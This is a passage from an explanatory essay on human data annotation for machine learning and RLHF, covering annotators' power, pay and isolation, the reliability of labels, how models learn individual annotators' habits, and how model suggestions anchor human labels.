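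| Domain expert | Labels in their own field, and sometimes the criteria | The items, and usually the purpose | Often, if hired to write the criteria |
| Annotator | One label at a time | The item and the guidelines | Rarely |
| End user | Whether to rate or correct an output | The output | No, unless the model is theirs alone |
| People affected by the model | Nothing inside the loop | At most, the result | Only from outside, through regulators, courts or the press |

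In academic projects, the client and the annotator are often the same person. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu et al., 2020) examined papers that trained programs to classify tweets. In 22 of the 74 papers that collected new labels, the authors did the labelling themselves, so they could rewrite a guideline as soon as it failed.

Team leaders and reviewers have more power than their place in the hierarchy suggests, because annotators work from the leader's reading of the rules. *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on the safety of language models in African languages, had three native speakers label the data for each language. One coordinator per language oversaw their recruitment, guided their work and validated the results. If a coordinator misunderstood a category, all three annotators could repeat the mistake, and the coordinator could then miss it when validating their labels.

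Annotators sometimes change the guidelines. Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator in the Loop*, hired two small groups through a staffing agency to label qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage in news comments. In three 90-minute training sessions, the annotators tried out the definitions and explained where they got stuck, and the researchers revised the wording. After training, the definitions stayed fixed, although weekly meetings continued. The researchers had already picked the six qualities from a list of more than 20, so the annotators could influence how "moral outrage" was defined but not whether to label it. Some communities write the rules themselves.

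People affected by a model have the least say. In February 2026, workers annotating footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses said they had seen sensitive and seemingly private scenes, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). The people in such footage have no role in the labelling process that would let them object. Their complaint has to go through others, in this case both the annotators who talked to journalists and Kenya's data protection office, which confirmed an investigation in March (HapaKenya, 2026).

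### Whose view does a label express?

Guidelines tell annotators how to label but often don't specify whose view the label should express. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three accounts of what an annotator contributes.

On the extension account, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A good label is the one the designers would have given, so the designers have no reason to hesitate before overruling an annotator. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When hiring annotators, they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off. The shared chat room fits this account too.

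On the evidence account, a label gives the designers a reason to believe something they didn't already know. It can be evidence about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early RLHF work under this account because the researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement.

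On the authority account, designers have a reason to act on a label because of who the annotators are, even if they think the annotators are wrong. Coyne compares the annotators to a small legislature. The group must be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company must accept its decisions. Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has this kind of authority, so designers who use a single-annotator loop can't appeal to it.

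Real projects are hard to classify. Anthropic let people interpret "harmless" as they saw fit, which could also be a way of giving them authority. The stronger reason to doubt that reading is who Anthropic hired. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, they all lived in the United States, 68 percent were white, and more than 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's education. Coyne's own example of authority is "jury learning", a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets the system's operator choose which groups decide, and in what proportion, which leaves much of the authority with the operator.

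An obvious objection to the authority account is that annotators answer to the company that pays them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then let those agencies bind them. The comparison is limited because agency officials usually have a legal mandate and are hard to dismiss, while annotators on a platform have neither protection.

### A disputed answer about medicine

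Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three hours ago, still have a headache and want to take two more. In answer A, the chatbot tells them to wait until at least four hours after the last dose and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. In answer B, it declines to discuss doses and sends them to a pharmacist. Ten annotators compare the answers, and six prefer A.

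| Account | Whom to recruit | What the 6–4 split means | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who are good at predicting the company's view | Some annotators have misread what the company wants | The company picks the answer, then retrains or drops those who keep diverging |
| Evidence about facts | Pharmacists and doctors | Somebody is probably mistaken | Take the majority view, or look for the mistake |
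| Evidence about community views | A representative sample of the public | Opinion is divided | Record 60 percent, because the division is the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative group that the company has agreed to follow | Reasonable people want different things from a chatbot | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as a vote, and abide by the result |

The same ten votes can therefore justify firing four people, consulting a textbook, publishing a percentage or changing the chatbot. Inter-annotator agreement is a sensible check for the first two rows, but Coyne advises against it for the last two, because annotators should disagree when the population they come from does.

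Coyne recommends the factual kind of evidence for medication doses, arguing that a model's designers know no more about them than the annotators do. Ordinary crowd workers may know no more than the designers, so in practice this means recruiting people with medical training. But comparing A and B also involves deciding whether a chatbot should give strangers doses at all. Pharmacists can say how often people take too much paracetamol, but that doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable for a quick answer. Coyne proposes asking such questions separately and recruiting different people for each. This costs more, and Coyne acknowledges that someone then has to decide how much each result counts.

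Annotators who aren't told which account applies have to choose one. InstructGPT's annotators had instructions to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". One annotator might judge the paracetamol answers as a doctor would and another as the company's lawyer would, so they could disagree about the answers even if they agreed about the medicine. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain the low agreement in many RLHF projects. That is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that varies the instructions.

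A company can also claim in public to follow one account while following another in practice. If it recruits doctors, overrules those who prefer A and then points to its doctors when a user is harmed, it shifts the blame for a decision it made itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering".

The three accounts also differ on whether annotators should have contact with the designers. Coyne criticises Anthropic's early project for running a Slack channel about hard cases, because the researchers' opinions could dilute the independent judgments they wanted to collect. InstructGPT's aim, however, required this kind of channel.

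### How annotators come to be isolated

Researchers have good reason to keep annotators apart while they label, because agreement between two people is weak evidence if the second has seen the first one's answer. Geiger and colleagues describe independent labelling as basic good practice in content analysis, the social-science method of sorting texts into categories. But independent labelling doesn't require permanent isolation. Their own annotators labelled papers separately and then met every week to settle their differences. Much of the isolation in commercial work comes instead from how firms divide the work, pay for it and check it.

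Each car photograph is a separate small task, so the firm can give it to whoever is free, and that person doesn't need to know who has the next one. The contractors in Sofia mostly worked remotely, and the firm paid them per picture or per annotation, so talking to each other cost them money. For example, someone who labels 60 pictures an hour at 10 cents each loses a dollar by spending ten minutes on a colleague's question, and the colleague loses another.

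Time limits have a similar effect. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union of technology workers and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those given an estimated completion time for their tasks felt it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87 percent of respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. The union has an interest in these results, and the 160 respondents may not be typical of the workforce.

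Confidentiality agreements restrict what workers can discuss with outsiders, and according to the same report, workers fear that organising would breach them. The agreements also keep guidelines out of public view. Miceli and colleagues had to sign such agreements before starting fieldwork, and the client whose project involved damaged cars asked them not to publish its labels.

Quality scores can discourage disagreement even where people are free to talk. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) recruited only crowd workers with approval ratings of 95 to 100 percent. At that threshold, someone with 100 reviewed tasks can have at most five rejections. If employers reject labels that differ from the majority's, it is safer for annotators to guess what others will say than to report an unusual reading, even when they know something the others don't, such as a running joke. This risk depends on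 what the score measures. The study also used four test questions, chosen because earlier annotators had strongly agreed on them. Such questions catch carelessness without penalising anyone's opinion on a disputed case.

### What employers and vendors say

The client in the car project saw its labels as a strategic advantage over competitors. Eva gave a different reason why the annotators didn't know the purpose of their work. She said many people find it too difficult to imagine what the data are for. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as good value as a smaller dataset with more checking.

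Both firms that Miceli and colleagues visited describe their work as a social mission and practise "impact sourcing", which means hiring people from poor or vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires firm employed young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and the Sofia firm employed refugees and migrants, with a preference for women. In Sofia, where annotators worked remotely, most of those interviewed were satisfied with their pay and flexible hours, though many wanted steadier work. In Buenos Aires, annotators had salaries, benefits and colleagues in the same office, but they earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, and complained about fixed shifts and the ban on working from home. A comparison of two firms in different countries can't establish causes, but the annotators who shared an office were not more satisfied than those who worked remotely, so isolation and poor conditions need separate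 remedies.

Some vendors provide ways for annotators to talk. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a collection of human preference data, the vendor Scale AI offers round-the-clock support, discussion channels with trained moderators and an anonymous hotline. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and regional living costs, and lists the rates openly on its platform. This account gives the vendor's side, but it is evidence against the common assumption that everyone who works through a platform is isolated. The informal forums that crowd workers run and the answers that team leaders such as Ali give are further evidence. But a support channel gives annotators no power over the guidelines unless someone passes their questions on to the client.

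### Pay, layoffs and lawsuits

The American workers in the union's survey reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Thirty percent said they were paid for that time. A worker at the median wage and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours a week earns about $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

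The best-documented dispute concerns Sama, a contractor that labelled data for Meta in Nairobi. It began with content moderators, who remove harmful posts, rather than annotators. Former moderators sued in 2022 over low wages and poor mental health support. Meta's lawyers argued that a Kenyan employment court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company and that the moderators were not Meta's employees. A judge ruled in April 2023 that the court could hear the case, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A month later, more than 150 moderators who worked on content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI formed a union. Thirty former moderators have separately claimed 3.6 billion shillings, and one worker alleges that the companies dismissed anyone who disobeyed, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

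Sama stopped moderating content for Meta but went on labelling data. In April 2026, less than two months after the newspaper reports about the smart-glasses footage, it announced that Meta had ended a major contract and that more than 1,000 people would lose their jobs, according to AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama attributed the decision to changes in Meta's programmes. The timing suggests that the newspaper reports may have played a part, but doesn't prove it. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* points to a broader weakness in Kenya's AI outsourcing, its dependence on a handful of large American clients. In November, Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and blamed lawsuits, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

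When a model's developers lose a vendor, they can also lose knowledge. Experienced annotators and team leaders remember how they settled odd cases, and that knowledge leaves with them unless somebody has written it down.

### What researchers write down

Published papers often leave out details about annotators and their work. Of the 74 papers with new labels that Geiger and colleagues examined, 63 gave no information about interactive training, in which annotators could ask questions or get feedback. A video or written manual didn't count. This didn't especially worry the researchers, because many labelling tasks need no special training. It is harder to excuse the 18 papers that didn't say who the annotators were, or the 34 that didn't say whether more than one person had labelled any item. None of the 11 papers that used crowd workers mentioned pay.

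Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues published a much larger count, *Who Annotates in NLP?*, in June 2026. They used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The model's answers matched a human-checked set about as closely as the human annotators' answers had matched one another.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
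|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Released guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotator training | 18.7% |

The training figure is close to the 15 percent in the older study, but the two studies cover different fields and define training differently, so comparing them can't show whether practice has improved. Within the newer sample, reporting improved mostly before 2022, when a leading association in the field introduced a checklist for authors. Progress slowed afterwards, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect from the checklist. They also warn that a missing detail doesn't mean the researchers skipped the step, and that their search terms favoured papers that discuss annotation prominently, so the true reporting rates may be lower. Their seven category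 headings, which range from workload to pay, don't include contact between annotators.

Company documents give no more detail. Anthropic described how it selected the crowd workers for its 2022 project, but for Claude 3, two years later, *Decoding Alignment* quotes only a general statement about outside platforms, similar to the one for Claude Opus 5.

### Annotation as measurement

In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue that annotation needs more than better records. Drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews, they propose treating annotation as social scientists treat measurement. A team defines the concept, builds an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument to the data, and then checks the results for reliability and validity. Reliability means that a repeat would give the same result, and inter-annotator agreement is evidence only of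 this. Validity means that the result is correct. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid.

Harvey and colleagues also separate five sources of trouble: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. All five could produce a three-to-two vote on "Well, you would say that":

- Someone pressed the wrong key, and a second look would fix it.
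- The guidelines don't mention sarcasm, so somebody has to rewrite them.
- The screen shows the remark without the conversation around it, and no annotator could judge it until the site shows more.
- The annotators understand the remark in the same way but differ over how rude is too rude.
- People from one background have often heard the phrase as a put-down and others haven't, so the result depends on whom the site recruited.

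To tell the cases apart, somebody has to ask the annotators for their reasons or look at how the site set up the task. Annotators also can't make most of the repairs themselves, because these involve changing the guidelines, the screen or the recruitment.

All ten interviewees held research roles in North America, and nine had managed annotation projects as well as labelling data. They were much better placed to change a guideline than Ali's team, so the proposal may underestimate how hard it is for annotators to get a problem to someone who can fix it.

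Measurement also fits some of Coyne's accounts better than others. It suits the question of whether four hours is a safe gap between doses, because the labels can be checked against a fact. If a representative group votes on whether chatbots should give doses at all, its decision can be fair or unfair, but on the authority account there is no right answer before the vote to check it against.

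## What does a model learn from one person's labels?

Of the five possible causes of a split vote, a wrong key press usually harms a model least. Such slips are random, so a model trained on many comments has no pattern to learn from them. But if an annotator has a habit, such as reading all sarcasm as harmless, the model learns it as if it were part of the task.

Suppose two annotators each mislabel 5 percent of the news site's comments. One presses the wrong key at random. The other labels every sarcastic attack as harmless, and sarcastic attacks make up 5 percent of the comments. The site trains a separate model on each person's labels. If both models learned everything there was to learn, the results would be:

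| Annotator's errors | Score on that annotator's test labels | Comments the model gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 95% | 100% |
| A habit | 100% | 95% |

Going by the test scores, the site would choose the worse model.

Slips cancel out only if the model sees several comments of the same kind. If an annotator slips on one comment in ten, a kind of comment that appears once in training has a 10 percent chance of carrying the wrong label. The chance that most of its labels are wrong falls to 2.8 percent if it appears three times, and to less than 0.1 percent if it appears nine times. A habit produces the same wrong label every time, so more data from the same person reinforces the error.

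In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) simulated how random and systematic labelling errors affect a model. They generated 3,000 artificial items with known correct labels, then corrupted the labels as a human might. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the errors were random, the network scored higher on the correct labels. When the simulated annotator overused one of the five labels, the network overused it too, and its score on the corrupted labels could be misleadingly high.

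At the time, many researchers treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels were good enough. In the simulation, the inflated scores began below a kappa of about 0.55 when the data strongly predicted the correct label, but they could appear even above 0.8 when the data predicted it weakly. These thresholds come from a very simple artificial task and won't carry over to real projects, but the mechanism should, because machine learning picks up patterns whether they come from the task or from an annotator's habits.

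### Recognising the writer

Real datasets rarely come with a second, correct set of labels. Geva and colleagues looked for annotators' habits another way, by testing whether a model performs better when it is given the identity of each example's writer. If a question tests only science, knowing who wrote it shouldn't help anyone answer it.

Besides OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, they used MNLI, for which 380 people wrote sentences that followed from a given sentence, contradicted it or did neither. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each dataset.

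| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Accuracy without the annotator's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with it | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Recognition of the busiest annotators (F1) | 0.8 for the busiest | 0.76 to 0.91 | Below 0.5 |
| Change in accuracy on unseen annotators, in points | −23.3 to −12.4 | −9.5 to +6.5 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

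In the first experiment, the researchers added an annotator identifier to every example. Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p was about 0.12). In the second experiment, the model had to identify from the text alone which of the five busiest annotators had written each example, or whether somebody else had. It recognised the busiest writers in the two smaller datasets well, so it could learn their habits without the identifier.

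In their third experiment, Geva and colleagues removed five less productive annotators from the training data and tested the model on what those five had written. They did this with five such groups per dataset and compared each result with the result from a random test set of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for every group, by up to 23 points. But the test sets were tiny. The group with the largest drop had written about 44 questions (0.8 percent of the dataset), so 23 points is about ten questions. The fact that accuracy fell for all five groups is stronger evidence than the size of any one drop.

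Some people may simply write harder questions. To check this, the researchers held out each of the five busiest annotators in turn, then moved 10, 20 or 30 percent of that person's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. This should raise accuracy if the model was unfamiliar with the writer, but make little difference if the questions were just hard. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five annotators in both smaller datasets. This is good evidence against difficulty as the main cause, but it doesn't isolate writing style, because a person who writes several questions on related facts also gives the model those facts.

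On MNLI, the same change had almost no effect. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model was less sensitive to individual annotators because MNLI is larger and its annotators shared the work more evenly. Its busiest annotator wrote under 10 percent of the examples, compared with 24 percent in OpenBookQA.

All these annotators wrote text, which leaves far more room for habits than choosing "attack" or "not an attack". *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) reports a test closer to ordinary labelling, in which models were trained on labels from 70 percent of the annotators and tested on labels from the other 30 percent. Accuracy fell little or not at all on most of the datasets with many annotators, but on sentiment it fell a lot for one method, which represents people by their patterns of labels. These models had learned from many people, so the result is only weak evidence that a model trained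 on one person's labels would work for others.

A later study of question writing also found a weaker effect than Geva and colleagues had. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, collected 1,225 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages from 73 crowd workers. They describe their experiment as replicating the earlier result, but their figures barely support this. In seven comparisons, models tested on questions from new annotators scored between 0.9 points lower and 2.3 points higher than models tested on a random mixture. One likely reason is that the researchers asked nobody to write more than 32 questions, so no one could dominate the dataset. Neither study establishes how strongly today's much larger models pick up one writer's habits.

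### Shortcuts and shared habits

Malaviya and colleagues found a clearer effect when they looked at how annotators worked. They recorded signs of shortcuts, such as spending little time on a question, copying phrases from the passage, taking the answer from its first or last sentence, or writing the correct option first. Annotators who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, a standard psychological test of whether people stop to reflect.

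When annotators take shortcuts, models can answer their questions for the wrong reasons. A model given the passage and the four options but not the question chose correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Such models generally did better on questions by annotators who took more shortcuts. The researchers also trained models on questions from the third of annotators who scored highest on each sign of shortcuts, and on questions from random groups of annotators. In five of seven comparisons, models trained on the shortcut-takers' questions were more than 3 points less accurate on other people's questions than models trained on the random groups' questions. Neither the length of the passage nor the number of questions a person had already written predicted when they would take shortcuts, so shorter shifts alone may not help.

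Whole groups can share a habit too. Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, returned to the Wikipedia comments and compared groups of annotators on comments that both had labelled:

| Groups compared | Share labelled as personal attacks |
|---|---|
| Native / non-native English speakers | 20.0% / 14.4% |
| Over 30 / under 30 | 18.5% / 15.8% |
| Women / men | 18.7% / 16.0% |

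On these averages, a news site with one native speaker as its annotator would label almost 40 percent more comments as attacks than a site with one non-native speaker. The site can't decide whom to hire from this difference alone, because native speakers may catch put-downs that others miss, or people may legitimately differ over how rude is too rude. Liu and colleagues had no correct labels either, so they estimated each person's errors against the majority vote. This method counts annotators as wrong when they correctly spot an insult that most others miss.

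### When the standard moves

One person's habits also change. After 300 comments, the annotator may have seen so many insults that "You would say that" no longer seems worth marking. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, named this "concept evolution". People refine their idea of a category as they work, and their early labels may no longer fit it. In the paper's experiments, people labelled more consistently with tools that let them group items and revisit their decisions than with ordinary labelling.

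Suppose the annotator marks 80 percent of sarcastic comments as attacks in January but only 40 percent in June. If the training set contains equal numbers of sarcastic comments from each month, the model learns a rate of about 60 percent, which matches neither standard. A random test set contains the same mixture, so the test score won't show that the standard changed. To find out, the site has to compare labels by date or have the annotator relabel some January comments.

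Labeling can also be designed to help people revise their definitions. *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with five content moderation experts, who typically started with a rough definition and then looked for borderline images to sharpen it. The paper's image classification system follows the same steps. If someone asks for "healthy food", a language model suggests narrower categories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the person decides which ones count. The system then finds borderline pictures, such as salads with creamy dressing. The person might reject a salad with too much cream but accept one with a light drizzle, and the system rewrites the definition to match.

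In 18 90-minute sessions, the resulting classifiers had F1 scores 7.5 percent higher than those from a system in which a language model broke down the concept by itself, and more than 3 percent higher than those from people who refined their concepts by hand. Participants said they understood their own concepts better, though the system's suggestions may have shaped those concepts as well as clarified them.

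The method could cause trouble in longer projects because, at each step, the system picks the definition that best fits all the labels so far, including those from before the person changed their mind. Someone who allowed creamy salads in the first round and rejects them in the fourth has to correct the old labels, or the system will keep trying to fit them.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring how often annotators repeat their own labels as well as how often they agree with others. The two measures together suggest different causes of trouble:

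| | Annotators agree with each other | Annotators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| They repeat their own labels | Straightforward items, good labels | Different perspectives on a subjective question |
| They change their own labels | Systematic errors | Ambiguous or difficult items |

With only one annotator, a loop can measure only whether that person gives the same item the same label each time. An annotator who always does so may be labelling easy items well or may hold a view that nobody else shares. *Consistency is Key* offers no way to tell which without a second person.

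### Preferences that may not exist until somebody asks

People sometimes answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that some people gave close to random answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind. For example, someone may accept an operation when told that its survival rate is 90 percent but refuse it when told that its death rate is 10 percent.

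Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF has the same problem, and that developers should check whether votes express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They propose four checks: asking the same question later, rewording it, changing the order of the answers, and comparing a person's ratings of related items. If the ratings change for no good reason, the person may have no opinion, have made one up on the spot, or have misread the task. These checks can't catch someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because their answers will be consistent.

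The researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM collection in which the same person had scored the same model's identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 of these reflected no real opinion. One annotator had scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. But the researchers selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases can't show how common such scoring is. The researchers also counted inconsistent scores in 136 of 683 pairs with nearly identical prompts, but only 65 of the 136 involved the same answer. In the other 71, the person may have scored the answers differently because one was better.

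For the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues turned to PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. They identified three pairs that made the same request in different words:

| Subject of the pair | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | Annotators whose ratings differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
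| Security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the security pair, more than a fifth of the annotators changed their rating by over 30 points, yet the averages hardly moved because the changes went in both directions. In the reactor pair, more of the change went one way, so averaging didn't remove it. With only one annotator, even changes like those in the security pair can't average out. A model trained on that person's rating would learn the effect of the wording as if it were a view about harm.

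A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Only one of the reactor prompts mentions ignoring alarms, so someone who knows little about reactors might reasonably think the other describes something less dangerous. Some of these swings may therefore come from a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of preferences.

### What the 18.6 percent means

The paper's best-known figures come from a different measure. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

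inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random sample of their ratings

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio near 0 means the person rates everything in a theme alike, and a ratio of 1 means their ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts.

The measure doesn't account for differences in harm between prompts within a theme. Suppose five privacy prompts range from finding a company's public phone number to tracking a former partner. One annotator rates all five at 90, so the variance is 0. Another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, so the variance is 800. If both people's ratings normally have a variance of 800, their ratios are 0 and 1. By this measure, the second person is inconsistent, although they may simply have noticed that the prompts differ. A high ratio may also reflect unstable opinions,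 but the measure can't distinguish between the two causes.

By this measure, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the shift in mean ratings after filtering. If the halves are equal in size, though, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half as much, about 6.6 points.

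The abstract also reports that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers simulated this by repeatedly drawing panels of five people and classifying a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different result for 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so for 11. It isn't clear how these counts produce the 18.6 percent figure. Seventeen is 18.6 percent of about 91 prompts, while the combined count of 28 is about the same share of 150. If the figure comes from the combined count, removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11 percent of the results. Panels from a random half would probably have changed some results too, so comparing against them would be fairer.

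So the choice of annotators can change which prompts count as harmful, but these figures don't show that the remaining annotators had more genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering by their measures produces a better reward model.

Their recommendation to repeat some items is sounder, because it avoids comparing different prompts, and a project with only one annotator can follow it. In their example, a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each repeats 5 percent of them, which adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't answer from memory.

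### The case for a single expert

A model can learn a standard that one person applies consistently. Suppose two editors each label half of the comments that call a politician a liar. One always labels them as attacks and the other never does. Each editor is consistent, but the model receives equal numbers of opposite labels and learns to score these comments at about 0.5. With either editor alone, it would learn a clear rule, which the site's staff could then write down and debate.

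This is the strongest reason for using one expert, and it works best when the concept belongs to that person, as in the healthy food example. It also applies when annotators stand in for a company that has already decided what it wants, as in Coyne's extension account. A radiologist's labels are different because their authority depends on being right about patients, which later tests can check.

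Where no such check exists, consistency can hide mistakes. The annotator who missed every sarcastic attack still produced a model with a perfect test score. Choosing annotators for their consistency can also skew the labels, since in PluriHarms the people who scored as more consistent were also stricter. Wang and colleagues point out that experts' labels can also shift as they see more examples.

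### Holding out people as well as items

If the same people labelled both the training and test items, a model can score better by learning their habits. Geva and colleagues therefore recommend using different annotators for the two sets, and testing on labels from new annotators during data collection.

A project with several annotators can hold out everything labelled by one or more of them, train on the rest, and compare the score with that from a random split of the same size. A clearly lower score on the held-out annotators suggests that the model has learned something specific to the people it trained on. Moving a few of a held-out person's items into training, as Geva and colleagues did, helps show whether the items were just hard. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests models on both familiar and unfamiliar annotators.

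Holding out both people and items is stricter but leaves some labels unused. Suppose ten people each label the same 100 comments, which gives 1,000 labels. If the site holds out two people and 20 comments, it can train on 8 × 80 = 640 labels and test on 2 × 20 = 40. It can't use the other 320, because each pairs a held-out person with a training comment or a training person with a held-out comment. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes the same problem in a dataset where many people judged many of the same situations. Its main results come from a split that holds out situations but allows the same annotators in both the training and test data.

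The news site can't hold out its only annotator, but it can ask a second person to label the 200 test comments without seeing the first person's labels. If the sorter agrees with the first annotator on 95 percent of the comments and with the second on 80 percent, it has learned the first annotator's labels well. The gap comes from differences between the two people, who must disagree on at least 15 percent of the comments. If the sorter agrees with each of them on only 80 percent, but they agree with each other on 94 percent, it has probably failed to learn something that both people recognize. With 200 comments, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 5 or 6 points, so small gaps may be due to chance.

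## What happens when the model and its annotator influence each other?

So far, the news site's annotator has labelled comments without seeing the model's answers. Many projects try to save time by having the model suggest a label, which the annotator accepts or changes. The corrected labels train the next model, which makes the next suggestions. Andersen and Maalej describe a machine's suggestion as a "second opinion" that helps people avoid overlooking things. But in this loop, the model learns from the annotator and the annotator sees the model's answer first, so the two opinions aren't independent.

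### Correcting the same model again and again

Suppose the model is wrong on 200 of every 1,000 comments. The annotator fixes 60 percent of its errors, which leaves 80, and mistakenly spoils 2 percent of its 800 correct answers, which adds 16. The new labels are therefore wrong on 96 comments, or 9.6 percent. If each retrained model reproduces the error rate of its labels, then

new error rate = 0.4 × old error rate + 0.02 × (1 − old error rate)

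The error rate falls to 5.6 percent and then 4.1 percent in the next two rounds, and settles near 3.2 percent, where the annotator spoils as many answers as they fix. This floor is the spoiling rate divided by the sum of the spoiling and fixing rates, 0.02 / 0.62. If the annotator fixed only 30 percent of errors, the floor would be about 6.3 percent.

In real loops, random labeling errors partly cancel out in training, so the model may be more accurate than its labels. But the errors that survive several rounds are probably the ones the annotator finds hardest to see, so the 60 percent figure is unlikely to hold.

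Suppose that sarcastic attacks make up 10 percent of the comments and the annotator labels all of them harmless, whatever the model suggests. The first model mislabels 20 percent of sarcastic attacks, the same rate as for all other comments.

| Model | Comments it gets wrong | Comments where the annotator changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| After one round | 18.6% | 6.8% |
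| After two rounds | 15.1% | 4.7% |
| Once settled | 12.9% | 3.5% |

The model reaches only 87 percent, although the annotator's corrections suggest that it improves from 80 percent to more than 96 percent. The first model caught most of the sarcastic attacks, but training on the corrections made later models miss all of them. As before, a test set labelled by the same annotator won't reveal this, and it would even make sarcasm look like the model's best category.

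### How suggestions change labels

This example assumes that seeing a suggestion doesn't affect the annotator's opinion, but people's judgments tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this effect on labelling in an experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, five people labelled each of 200 remarks from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Some saw only the remark. Others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

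A majority of annotators chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels when they worked without its suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent, depending on the format, when they could see them. All five annotators agreed on 8 percent of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and on 38 percent when the labels were already highlighted. The annotators had no contact with each other, so anyone using inter-annotator agreement to check quality would have mistaken the model's influence for independent confirmation.

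The annotators' labels also changed how good GPT-4 appeared to be. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. GPT-4's labels had an F1 of 0.47 when compared with those of unaided annotators, and the same labels had an F1 of 0.79 when compared with those of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. The suggestions could also have changed a researcher's conclusions. Unaided annotators identified 4 remarks about people basing vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw the text suggestions identified 19.

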